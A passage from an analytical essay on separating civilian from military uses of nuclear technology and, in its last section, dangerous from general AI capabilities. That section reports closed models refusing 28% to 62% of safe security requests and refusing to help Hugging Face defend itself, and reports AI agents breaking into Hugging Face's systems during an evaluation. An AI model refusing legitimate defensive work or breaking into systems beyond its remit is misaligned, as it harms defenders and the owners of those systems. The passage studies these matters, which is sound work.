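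For each measure he ran three models. The first controlled only for the passage of time, the second added wealth and industrial capacity, and the third added political factors such as rivalries, military disputes, alliances with nuclear powers and trade. In seven of the nine models, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero at the usual 95% level in any of them.

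He left out cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because an energy programme might lead to a bomb through them. If reactors lead to foreign training, and that training helps a state build a bomb, a model that holds training constant will miss this effect of the reactors. Leaving these factors out therefore avoided biasing the results against the view he was disputing. When he later added treaty membership and other measures of nuclear capacity as a check, the results hardly changed.

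The model most favourable to the traditional worry counted reactors under construction and controlled only for time. It estimated a positive effect with a p-value of 0.09, which rose to 0.26 when Miller removed Iran. The result therefore depends heavily on one country, but this doesn't show that the effect is absent. Without Iran, the estimate still implies that an energy programme roughly doubles the odds of seeking a bomb, though there are too few cases to tell whether that doubling is real.

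The estimate shrinks more when Miller allows for wealth and industry. Countries with an energy programme then have 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. The corresponding figure for industrial capacity is 7.24. A country counts as industrial here if it makes its own steel and can generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity. Such a country could more easily build either a power station or a bomb, which would explain why the two sometimes appear together. (A large reactor might itself help to push a country over the 5,000-megawatt line, so the model could credit industry with a little of what belongs to nuclear power.)

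Miller also ran 24 more models, adding the control factors one at a time. Only one showed a significantly higher chance of seeking weapons among countries with energy programmes, and the effect disappeared once he included industrial capacity. His conclusion that energy programmes have no large and obvious effect seems sound. A modest effect is still quite possible, and he acknowledges that his tests have limited power because there have been so few weapons programmes. The published summary of his article makes the stronger claim that countries with energy programmes "are not more likely" to seek or acquire weapons.

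### From a weapons programme to a bomb

An energy programme might still help a government that has already decided to build a bomb. Of the nine countries that had an energy programme when their pursuit of weapons ended (or in 2017, if it may still have been under way), four (44%) acquired nuclear weapons: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight without one, three (37.5%) did: China, Israel and North Korea. With so few countries, the difference means very little.

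North Korea is the doubtful case here. An international consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the following year, three years before the country's first nuclear test. North Korea had kept its own reactors secret for years, and satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed no power lines connected to them. Miller therefore counts it as having no energy programme. If he had counted the reactors as an energy programme, the success rates would have been 50% with a programme and 28.5% without one.

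Other lists of weapons programmes give different results. On Philipp Bleek's list, countries without an energy programme succeeded more often than countries with one, 60% to 50%. If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, countries without one succeeded slightly less often. On Jo and Gartzke's list, countries without an energy programme succeeded more often however North Korea is classified.

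This only weakly supports the idea that civilian programmes provide a decisive technical advantage. If they did, we would expect countries with reactors to finish their bombs noticeably more often. Miller thinks the technical advantage is real but that closer surveillance and the threat of sanctions offset it. His figures can't show how much easier it would have been to build a bomb without surveillance.

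Miller's figures suggest a rough value for p, the added probability of harm used in the test for justified suspicion, if the harm is a country getting a bomb. If a country without an energy programme has a 0.20% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, odds 1.4 times as high for a country with one would raise the 30-year chance from about 6% to 8%. About 40% of the countries that pursued weapons acquired them, so an energy programme would add a little under one percentage point to the chance that a country gets a bomb within 30 years.

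The estimate of one percentage point is an average over very different countries, and it would be higher for an industrial country with a dangerous rival. The true figure could easily be zero or several times larger. One percentage point is not negligible when the harm is a nuclear-armed state, but it is well below what one would guess from Gilinsky's description of energy programmes as the quickest and cheapest route to weapons.

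### Why both studies can be right

Miller left out research reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements for almost any kind of civilian nuclear help. The CIRUS reactor and the training that came with it are the clearest example of the difference, because both count as civilian help under Fuhrmann's definition but neither is an energy programme under Miller's.

Miller defends the narrower definition by pointing to current policy. Egypt and Turkey, for instance, already had research reactors and cooperation agreements, so the practical question was whether power reactors would add to the risk. He also thinks a test of nuclear knowledge in general would be "close to tautological", since nobody can build a bomb without such knowledge. That objection is fair for knowledge as a whole but not for each form of help, because a government deciding whether to supply a research reactor or train 50 engineers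 still needs to know how much that would raise the chance of a bomb.

The two studies also seem to disagree about power reactors. In later work that Miller cites, Fuhrmann found that countries with agreements about nuclear energy in particular were more likely to seek weapons. Miller replies that more than 20 countries signed such agreements but never began to build a power reactor. These countries are important because five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the seven that Miller lists as having pursued weapons without an energy programme.

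Two of the five, Iraq and Libya, help explain why the studies can reach different results. Both sought a bomb, but Fuhrmann's dissertation counts them as having civilian agreements, which strengthens the link, while Miller counts them as having no energy programme, which weakens it. The two studies also differ on which countries sought a bomb. Way's updated list of weapons programmes, which Miller used, includes Australia, Egypt and Syria, but the lists in Fuhrmann's dissertation don't. Miller doesn't give the dates of the agreements, so some governments may have signed only after they began pursuing weapons. But an agreement without a reactor can still bring training, contacts and an innocent explanation for an interest in nuclear technology.

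None of the five got a bomb. The other 19 countries on Miller's list, among them Denmark, New Zealand and Uruguay, did not pursue one. So even an agreement that never leads to a reactor is a poor reason for suspicion by itself. It is a much better reason when the country also faces a serious external threat or asks for enrichment or reprocessing technology.

### The claim that nuclear power prevents proliferation

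Some supporters of nuclear power have turned Miller's conclusion into a much stronger one. Michael Shellenberger, of the campaign group Environmental Progress, claimed that "nuclear energy prevents the spread of nuclear weapons". Ben Heard, an Australian advocate of nuclear power, wrote that embracing it makes a country "empirically less likely" to start a weapons programme, and cited Miller's article. Both pointed to Korea, where only the South has nuclear power stations and only the North has the bomb.

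WISE correctly objects that Miller did not find this. Most of his estimates were negative, but none was distinguishable from zero. The comparison of the two Koreas is also misleading, because South Korea did pursue nuclear weapons in the 1970s. It gave up partly because the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear supplies, so its power programme may have helped to stop it. This is evidence that suppliers can sometimes use nuclear trade to restrain a customer, but not that having nuclear power makes a state less inclined to seek weapons.

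The rest of WISE's rebuttal is less convincing. It points out that ten of the 17 countries that pursued weapons had an energy programme at the time, and argues that Australia and Iraq should be added, making 12, because their governments were interested in nuclear power. But a fair comparison would also reclassify every country that showed an interest in nuclear power and never sought a bomb, and WISE reclassifies only the two that sought one. In half of the original ten, the first power reactor also came after the weapons programme had begun, so it can't have caused the decision to seek weapons.

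WISE also accuses Miller of ignoring his only statistically significant result, which had a p-value of 0.10, and of avoiding a similar result in his regressions by adopting a stricter definition of significance. But Miller described the 0.10 as near the traditional benchmarks, and he applied the usual threshold of 0.05 to the regressions. WISE's criticism that he played down the figures on acquisition is better supported. His article calls the difference "substantial" if North Korea counts as having an energy programme, but then describes the evidence as "inconsistent and sensitive at best".

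WISE argues that if nobody had developed nuclear power, the world would have much less weapon material, far fewer nuclear experts and fewer nuclear-armed states. The first two are very likely, since power reactors have produced nearly all civilian plutonium. Neither study can test the third, because both compare countries within a world that already had a nuclear industry. In that world, even a country without reactors could hire foreign engineers or, like Pakistan, use designs stolen from a European enrichment company. If nuclear power makes bombs easier to build everywhere, comparing countries with and without reactors will miss that part of the effect.

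### Countries that stop short of a bomb

Both studies measure whether a country started a weapons programme and whether it got a bomb, but neither outcome captures nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having decided to. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* describes three ways in which latency can give an unarmed country influence over others. The country can threaten to build weapons, warn an attacker that it could build them in time to strike back later, or leave its rivals unsure whether it already has them. The chapter also argues that a country has to overcome serious obstacles to gain security this way.

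WISE says that Japan actively sought a latent weapons capability through its reprocessing programme, and that Miller was therefore wrong to treat it as a country that never pursued weapons. Japan's stock of separated plutonium gives it that capability but doesn't show that it wanted it, since Japan planned to use the plutonium as fuel. Way's definition counts technology with a civilian use as pursuit only when some other step towards a weapon accompanies it.

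Japan and Finland therefore look the same in Miller's data, although Japan could build a bomb much sooner. If a Japanese government ever decided to build one, researchers would date the weapons programme to that year, even though the plutonium would have come from decades of civilian work they had counted as harmless.

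## How governments tried to separate civilian use from weapons, and at what cost

American officials tried to separate peaceful from military nuclear work before anyone had built a nuclear power station. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to draw up a policy. Acheson brought in a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency. Their plan appeared that March in the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

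In a passage that Miller quotes, the consultants wrote that the bomb and the pursuit of a higher standard of living depend on "the same industry and same technology". They did not conclude that governments should give up the technology. They also rejected relying on inspection alone, because they thought inspectors could not police countries competing to develop atomic energy.

Instead, the consultants divided the industry by how dangerous each activity was. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, which reactors can also turn into weapon material. The authority would take over the activities that the consultants considered "intrinsically dangerous". Governments and their citizens would lose the legal right to carry out those activities, but governments would keep the safer work.

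Under this plan, nobody would have had to judge a government's intentions. Because only the authority could enrich uranium, a national enrichment plant would have broken the rules whatever its purpose. India could call its 1974 explosion peaceful partly because its suppliers had left it in control of reprocessing. The consultants considered power reactors safe if their fuel was "denatured", or mixed with isotopes that would make it hard to use in a bomb. The later dispute over reactor-grade plutonium suggests that they expected too much of denaturing.

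The United States proposed a revised version, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union blocked it. Atoms for Peace then spread reactors around the world and left governments free to build the dangerous plants themselves. Most later measures were attempts to achieve part of the separation the consultants had proposed.

### Conditions on exports

American pressure in the 1970s came closest to the 1946 idea. The United States kept selling power reactors but tried to stop other suppliers from selling the plants that produce weapon material. It pressed both sellers and buyers, and quarrelled with West Germany for about two years over a sale to Brazil. This campaign stopped or restricted sales to five countries, including Pakistan and South Korea.

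A supplier that refuses a sale alone may lose it to a competitor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's test, tries to prevent this by having its members apply the same conditions. A buyer has to accept IAEA safeguards on what it imports and promise to use it peacefully. The group has no court or police, so each member enforces these conditions through its own export licences. By 2017 its members included all five main reactor-supplying countries and 11 of the 12 that made fuel for light-water reactors, according to Miller, so buyers had few other suppliers.

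Safeguards on imports alone leave a gap, because a country can open its imported power station to inspectors and make plutonium in a reactor of its own. India was in roughly this position in 1974, with inspectors at the Rajasthan power station and none at CIRUS. The American export law of 1978 required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the United States had not supplied. A government that kept even one research reactor closed to inspectors could therefore lose the American fuel for its power stations. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition only in 1992, so for 14 years a buyer could avoid it by buying from other countries.

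Even safeguards on every declared facility don't reveal a government's secret plant, as Iraq's enrichment programme showed. In the 1990s the IAEA therefore drew up the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information to look for undeclared work.

### How reactors can hold a weapons programme back

Miller thinks policies like these explain why he found no clear link between power reactors and weapons programmes. A reactor makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also makes a weapons programme more likely to attract attention and more expensive to continue once other countries find out.

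Miller's evidence on detection comes from 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already checked these assessments against what later became known. The numbers below are calculated from Miller's percentages.

| The assessment of the weapons programme was | Country with an energy programme | Country without one |
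|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 (15%) | 17 (52%) |
| About right | 10 (37%) | 11 (33%) |
| Too high | 13 (48%) | 5 (15%) |
| Total | 27 | 33 |

American agencies were much less likely to underestimate a weapons programme if the country also had power reactors or was building them. But they were hardly more likely to be right, because overestimates mostly replaced the underestimates. The same thing would happen if analysts assumed that any country with reactors must be close to a bomb. Overestimates can help prevent proliferation by prompting early pressure, but they can also lead to sanctions against a country that is nowhere near a weapon.

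The agencies may have learned more from working reactors. When Miller counted only countries with a reactor in operation, both kinds of error were less common, though the drop in underestimates was not statistically significant. The 60 assessments may also not be typical, because governments choose which ones to declassify.

Between 1945 and 2000, countries seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they had a nuclear energy programme, compared with 8.9% of the years in which they didn't. Sanctions also threaten the fuel supply of countries with reactors, because most of them import it.

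Taiwan was seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s and imported more than 80% of its energy. At a 1977 meeting, most officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands about its nuclear programme, because reactors would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States put similar pressure on South Korea, and both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

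In the late 1940s, Swedish officials planned an energy programme that would generate electricity and also produce plutonium for a bomb. By 1963 they had worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper, but the fuel would have to come from the United States and would be subject to American inspections. The United States kept the price low to encourage this choice. Sweden chose these reactors, and a weapons programme would then have crippled its power industry.

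Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea were friendly with the United States or dependent on it, and Miller accepts that this makes them easy cases for his argument. American pressure was weaker or less effective on the four countries that acquired a bomb while they had an energy programme. France went ahead before the United States had a firm policy. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped the weapons programme. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States later waived them because it had other priorities.

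### A partly self-defeating prophecy

Miller suggests that the old fear that reactors would spread the bomb was partly a self-defeating prophecy. That fear led officials to watch reactors closely and threaten to cut off fuel, so fewer countries got the bomb.

If he is right, the low rate of proliferation does not show that the suspicion was needless. Suppose a city inspects its restaurants every month and few customers get food poisoning. The inspections may have helped, but most of the kitchens might have been clean anyway, and one would have to look at restaurants that nobody inspected to find out.

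The nearest equivalents are the countries that faced weak pressure. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan got the bomb, while Taiwan and South Korea, which faced strong pressure, did not. This fits Miller's account, but these are only six countries, and they differed in many other ways. It is reasonable to conclude that suspicion probably prevented some proliferation, though nobody can say how much.

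The suspicion that seems to have worked was also targeted. The United States could threaten Taiwan's fuel supply only because Taiwan had reactors that needed American fuel. If the United States had refused to sell reactors to anyone, it would not have had this leverage. Five days after India's test, an American government study still argued for a "vigorous" programme of nuclear trade because it would help the United States to influence other countries' programmes.

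The United States has less of this influence now. Of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017, American companies had sold only four abroad, and Russia had become the dominant exporter. Russia has usually taken back the used fuel from reactors it supplies, which also prevents the buyer from keeping the plutonium in it. But Miller doubts that Russia's support for strict rules will last.

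### Iran and the limits of inspection

Iran says that its enrichment is for civilian use, not for a bomb. Under a 2015 agreement, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235 in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limit. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

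Civilian use doesn't explain this stock. Iran has one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and reactors of that type use fuel enriched to about 5% at most. The stock contained roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. The agency estimates that it would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This doesn't prove that Iran had decided to build a bomb, since it might have wanted the option of building one or something to bargain with.

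Other governments knew about the stock because Iran was letting inspectors in. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day before June 2025. Safeguards gave a clear warning, but they could not stop Iran from enriching, and those governments did not manage to stop it peacefully.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that day. The United States joined the 12-day war that followed, and strikes hit nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The inspectors never saw the new plant, and Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is.

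American and Israeli strikes began a second war on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, but The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described the negotiations as still stuck as of 1 December. Iran says it won't readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war is definitively over. *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Iran's foreign ministry as saying the country has no plans to suspend or reduce enrichment.

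In a report dated 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. It had lost track of the uranium enriched to 60% and of another 8.6 tonnes enriched to lower levels. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this is a failure of verification and not evidence of diversion. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing the damaged plants.

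The strikes probably made it harder for Iran to produce more enriched uranium, but they also ended the inspections that could have shown whether it was building a bomb. The share of the harm they averted (*a* in the earlier test) depends on what happened to the 440 kg. If most of it is buried under rubble, the strikes may have delayed a bomb by several years. If Iran moved it to a small secret plant, the danger remains and other countries now know less about it.

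Inspectors were able to visit the Bushehr power station in September 2026. The uranium they cannot find came from enrichment plants, and Iran could have run Bushehr on imported fuel without building them.

### Saudi Arabia and South Korea

Governments can argue about enrichment in Saudi Arabia before anyone has built a plant there. On 22 July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement, named after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one before American companies can export reactors or fuel. The National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) says the United States has such agreements covering 50 countries.

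The 30-year deal with Saudi Arabia provides for American AP1000 power reactors worth tens of billions of dollars. According to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, Senator Ed Markey called the deal a matter of "megatons and not megawatts", because Saudi Arabia has plenty of oil, gas, wind and sun. But the reactors are the less worrying part of the deal. An AP1000 is a light-water reactor, and Saudi Arabia could not use its plutonium without a reprocessing plant.

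The terms on enrichment give more reason for concern. World Israel News' *US intel warns Saudis haven't ruled out nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia could eventually enrich uranium to just below 5%, and perhaps later to 20% after further study and another written agreement. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement, a promise that Americans call the "gold standard". Using the earlier count of 1,000 uranium atoms, the table shows how many a plant would still have to remove at each of these limits to reach 93%.

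| Uranium-235 | What the figure refers to | Atoms still to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 992 |
| 3.67% | Iran's limit under the 2015 agreement | 183 |
| 5% | First Saudi limit | 132 |
| 20% | Possible later Saudi limit | 27 |
| 60% | Iran's missing stock | 4 |

The deal also doesn't require Saudi Arabia to sign the Additional Protocol. Both omissions matter more because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman warned in 2018 that his country would get nuclear weapons if Iran did (Cato Institute, *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). American intelligence agencies think he has kept open the option of building a bomb, but they have not concluded that he has decided to build one.

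Supporters reply that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China or Russia. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* adds that Grossi considers the inspection terms satisfactory even without the protocol. In 2017 Miller similarly opposed insisting on the gold standard because he thought it would drive buyers to Russia. He expected the United States to prevent enrichment by quieter means, such as diplomacy and the threat of sanctions. The Saudi deal instead sets out a way for enrichment to go ahead, so his argument supports selling the reactors much more clearly than it supports that provision.

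The US-Saudi civilian nuclear deal takes effect in mid-December 2026 unless both houses of Congress reject it, and the president could veto a rejection. The Senate had not voted by 4 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

South Korea also wants enrichment and reprocessing, and it has a better commercial case than Saudi Arabia because it runs more than two dozen power reactors, while Saudi Arabia has none. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, the White House reversed the American policy of the 1970s by supporting a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the two countries' existing nuclear agreement.

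South Korea has so many reactors that its request to enrich uranium is less of a warning sign than the same request would be from a country with only a few. An enrichment plant could save it money or secure its fuel supply, but could also bring it closer to a bomb. Suppliers can't threaten it as easily as they did 50 years ago, because it now builds and exports reactors. South Korea may well not intend to build a bomb, but it once had a weapons programme and has a nuclear-armed neighbour, and either fact could become important under a different government.

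### What the suspicion cost

The harm done by suspicion depends partly on how many power stations it prevented, and direct refusals account for very few. Miller found that the United States and other countries tried to stop Libya and Iran from building power reactors but succeeded only with Libya. Taiwan and South Korea gave up their weapons programmes and kept their reactors.

Restrictions on reprocessing don't seem to have reduced electricity output much either. President Carter halted commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1977 because of the risk of proliferation. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but no company resumed the work for decades, which suggests it wasn't profitable.

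Public fear could have done far more damage, by making power stations politically harder to build. The experiment by Abdulla and colleagues can't show how much of that fear was about weapons. Other causes of the lost power stations are easier to identify. Nuclear power became more expensive relative to its competitors, particularly as natural gas got cheaper. Westinghouse, one of the largest American reactor exporters, filed for bankruptcy in 2017. The Fukushima accident reduced enthusiasm for nuclear power worldwide. Local opponents in the Texas poll worried most about radiation and waste. The weapons link was probably a minor cause, though its share can't be calculated from these figures.

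In 2013, the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, and greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They assumed that without nuclear power, countries would have burned fossil fuels instead, mainly coal. This is a fair assumption for most of that period, when wind and solar power were too expensive to replace reactors on a large scale.

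The assumption is much weaker for the future. Kharecha and Hansen projected that nuclear power would prevent between 420,000 and 7.04 million deaths by the middle of the century, depending largely on whether it replaced gas or coal. If nuclear power replaced wind and solar instead, as Lifton and Oreskes expect, the number would be close to zero.

By the historical estimate, if fear of weapons had prevented extra nuclear generation equal to 1% of what the world produced between 1971 and 2009, about 18,000 more people would have died. In the invented example used earlier, each new nuclear-armed state had a 2% chance of a strike that kills a million people, which is an expected 20,000 deaths. On these rough figures, stopping one state from getting the bomb would justify losing about that much generation.

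Miller names five countries (Germany, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Sweden) that arguably would have acquired nuclear weapons without American intelligence and sanctions. If he is right about all five, suspicion averted an expected 100,000 deaths, which would justify losing about 5% of nuclear generation. This result depends heavily on the invented 2% and on a death toll that a large nuclear war would far exceed. The calculation also compares the benefits of one kind of suspicion with the costs of another. Intelligence work and threats to fuel supplies did most to restrain those countries, while public dread did most to reduce the number of reactors. Public dread may have helped indirectly by giving politicians a reason to pass laws like the one in 1978, but most of the safety probably came from measures that stopped few power stations from being built.

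Targeted suspicion can still be very expensive when governments act on it by going to war. Donald Trump has long insisted that he went to war in 2026 to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The fighting disrupted world energy markets, and by December Iran and the United States were still in a standoff over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil.

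## Whether dangerous AI capabilities can be separated from general ones

An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 in a country's stores knows that it isn't fuel for a power station. AI models have no equally simple test, because any dangerous abilities depend on the same weights as the useful ones.

Developers can still try to separate dangerous capabilities from general ones in three ways. They can keep a dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make nerve gas, out of what the model learns. They can leave the ability in and control what the model will do, for example by making it refuse to share the recipe. Or they can control who may use the model, for example by letting only an army laboratory that works on protection against nerve gas discuss the subject with it.

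The choice matters most for open-weight models, because neither refusals nor a list of approved customers can restrain someone who has the weights. Knowledge that the model never had is harder to recover. Researchers have studied the dangers of hacking and biology most closely, and so far the two look very different.

### Where Claude Mythos Preview got its hacking skill

On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. It gave access only to selected companies and software developers, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

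An attacker needs to find a vulnerability, a mistake in a program, and then write an exploit, code that uses the mistake to do something the program should prevent. Earlier Claude models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

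Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the British government's own tests. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, so the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems.

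The institute also reported that the model failed a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, but that result is out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research institute that tracks AI progress, records that the version given to Anthropic's partners completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

These tests measured the model's skill but don't show how the model acquired it. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained the model directly on hacking, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. It could have done so with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards successful attempts. Hacking suits this method well because a computer can easily check whether an attack has succeeded and there is plenty of free software to practise on.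 The model also seems to have improved far more at hacking than at most other things, as one would expect after targeted practice.

The most natural reading of Carlini and colleagues' statement contradicts this. But "general improvements in code" could include practice at finding and fixing bugs, which is close to hacking, so the two explanations may overlap.

A sudden jump in one skill could also come from a general gain in reliability. Suppose an exploit requires 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 36%.

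Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure about vulnerability discovery. Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use of the model, so they may simply have searched harder. In curl, a program that other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

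Epoch AI measured the size of the jump, but its results fit either explanation of the cause. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, giving only one of them practice on security tasks, and compare them. Only Anthropic could run that experiment.

The two explanations have different implications for separability:

- **General improvement.** A developer can't leave the skill out without making the model a worse programmer. It has to rely on refusals and restricted access.
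- **Targeted training.** A developer can skip the hacking practice and still sell a good programming model. But another developer can choose to include it, perhaps without needing a larger model.

If hacking skill is easy to leave out of a model, it is probably also easy for someone else to add. Neither explanation gives reason to hope that the skill will stay rare for long.

Developers might instead try to keep the ability to find flaws, which defenders need, and drop the ability to exploit them. But defenders benefit from exploits too. According to Epoch AI, writing an exploit helps confirm that a suspected flaw is real, which seems to be one reason Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models. If it couldn't write exploits, people would have to check more of its reports by hand.

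### Refusing dangerous requests without refusing safe ones

If a model has the skill, its developer can try to make it refuse harmful requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well ten models refused such requests. It collected 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities and made three requests about each: explain the flaw, write a demonstration that it is real, and write a working attack.

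Saebo and colleagues classed every explanation as safe and every working attack as risky. The demonstrations were harder to classify, because some only crash a program while others are almost finished attacks. Three security experts rated each demonstration from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. Ratings of 1 and 2 counted as safe, and 3 and 4 as risky.

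This line seems to mark a real difference. An open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 26 of 27 attacks when given demonstrations rated 4, compared with 15 without them. But experts found the line hard to draw, and two who rated the same demonstration put it on opposite sides about 18% of the time.

The models did much worse. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The other two closed models helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling risky demonstrations from safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. They succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, and at a similar share of the safe ones.

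Excessive refusals can hurt defenders during an attack. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues recount that Hugging Face then asked leading AI models for help with its defence, but the models refused and the company turned to open-weight models instead. Those refusals added to the benefits lost (*B* in the earlier test) and did not help stop the attack.

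Better training might reduce mistakes, but the text of a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. A programmer who maintains a piece of software and a thief who wants to break into it can send identical requests. If they both ask for a demonstration that is almost an attack, a model that is given only the text has to help both or neither.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

Dangerous biology is a better candidate for separation during learning, because much of it consists of specific facts found in relatively few documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed such documents before training and measured what the resulting models knew.

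They drew up a list of terms typical of about 24,000 documents on biology that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. A program then flagged every document in the training data that contained at least two of those terms. The stricter version of the filter deleted all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, used for a later stage, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The milder version needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

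O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this quiz, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made harder versions. In one, the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance.

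O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss in the filtered models' general knowledge outside biology, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. The filtered models also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with the best earlier safeguards, though O'Brien and colleagues say this is still not a very large amount.

This evidence has important limits. The models were much weaker than leading ones, since the unfiltered model got only about half of the original quiz right. A quiz also tests recall, while making a weapon would require planning and laboratory work. And a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. This may matter less than it seems, because someone who already has the information needs the model less.

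Deleting whole documents from the training data also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related ones such as biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth.

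The filtered model scored at around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Filtering also worked better as the models got larger. These results are encouraging, though the largest model was still tiny compared with leading ones. Medicine is also a much larger subject than biological weapons, and a model that knew no medicine would be a poor product, but the same method could work for a dangerous subject.

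Filtering worked less well with protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as a chatbot learns from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, enlarging the filtered models improved their performance on viral proteins only about a third as much as enlarging unfiltered models did. Their performance on other proteins improved nearly as much as that of the unfiltered models.

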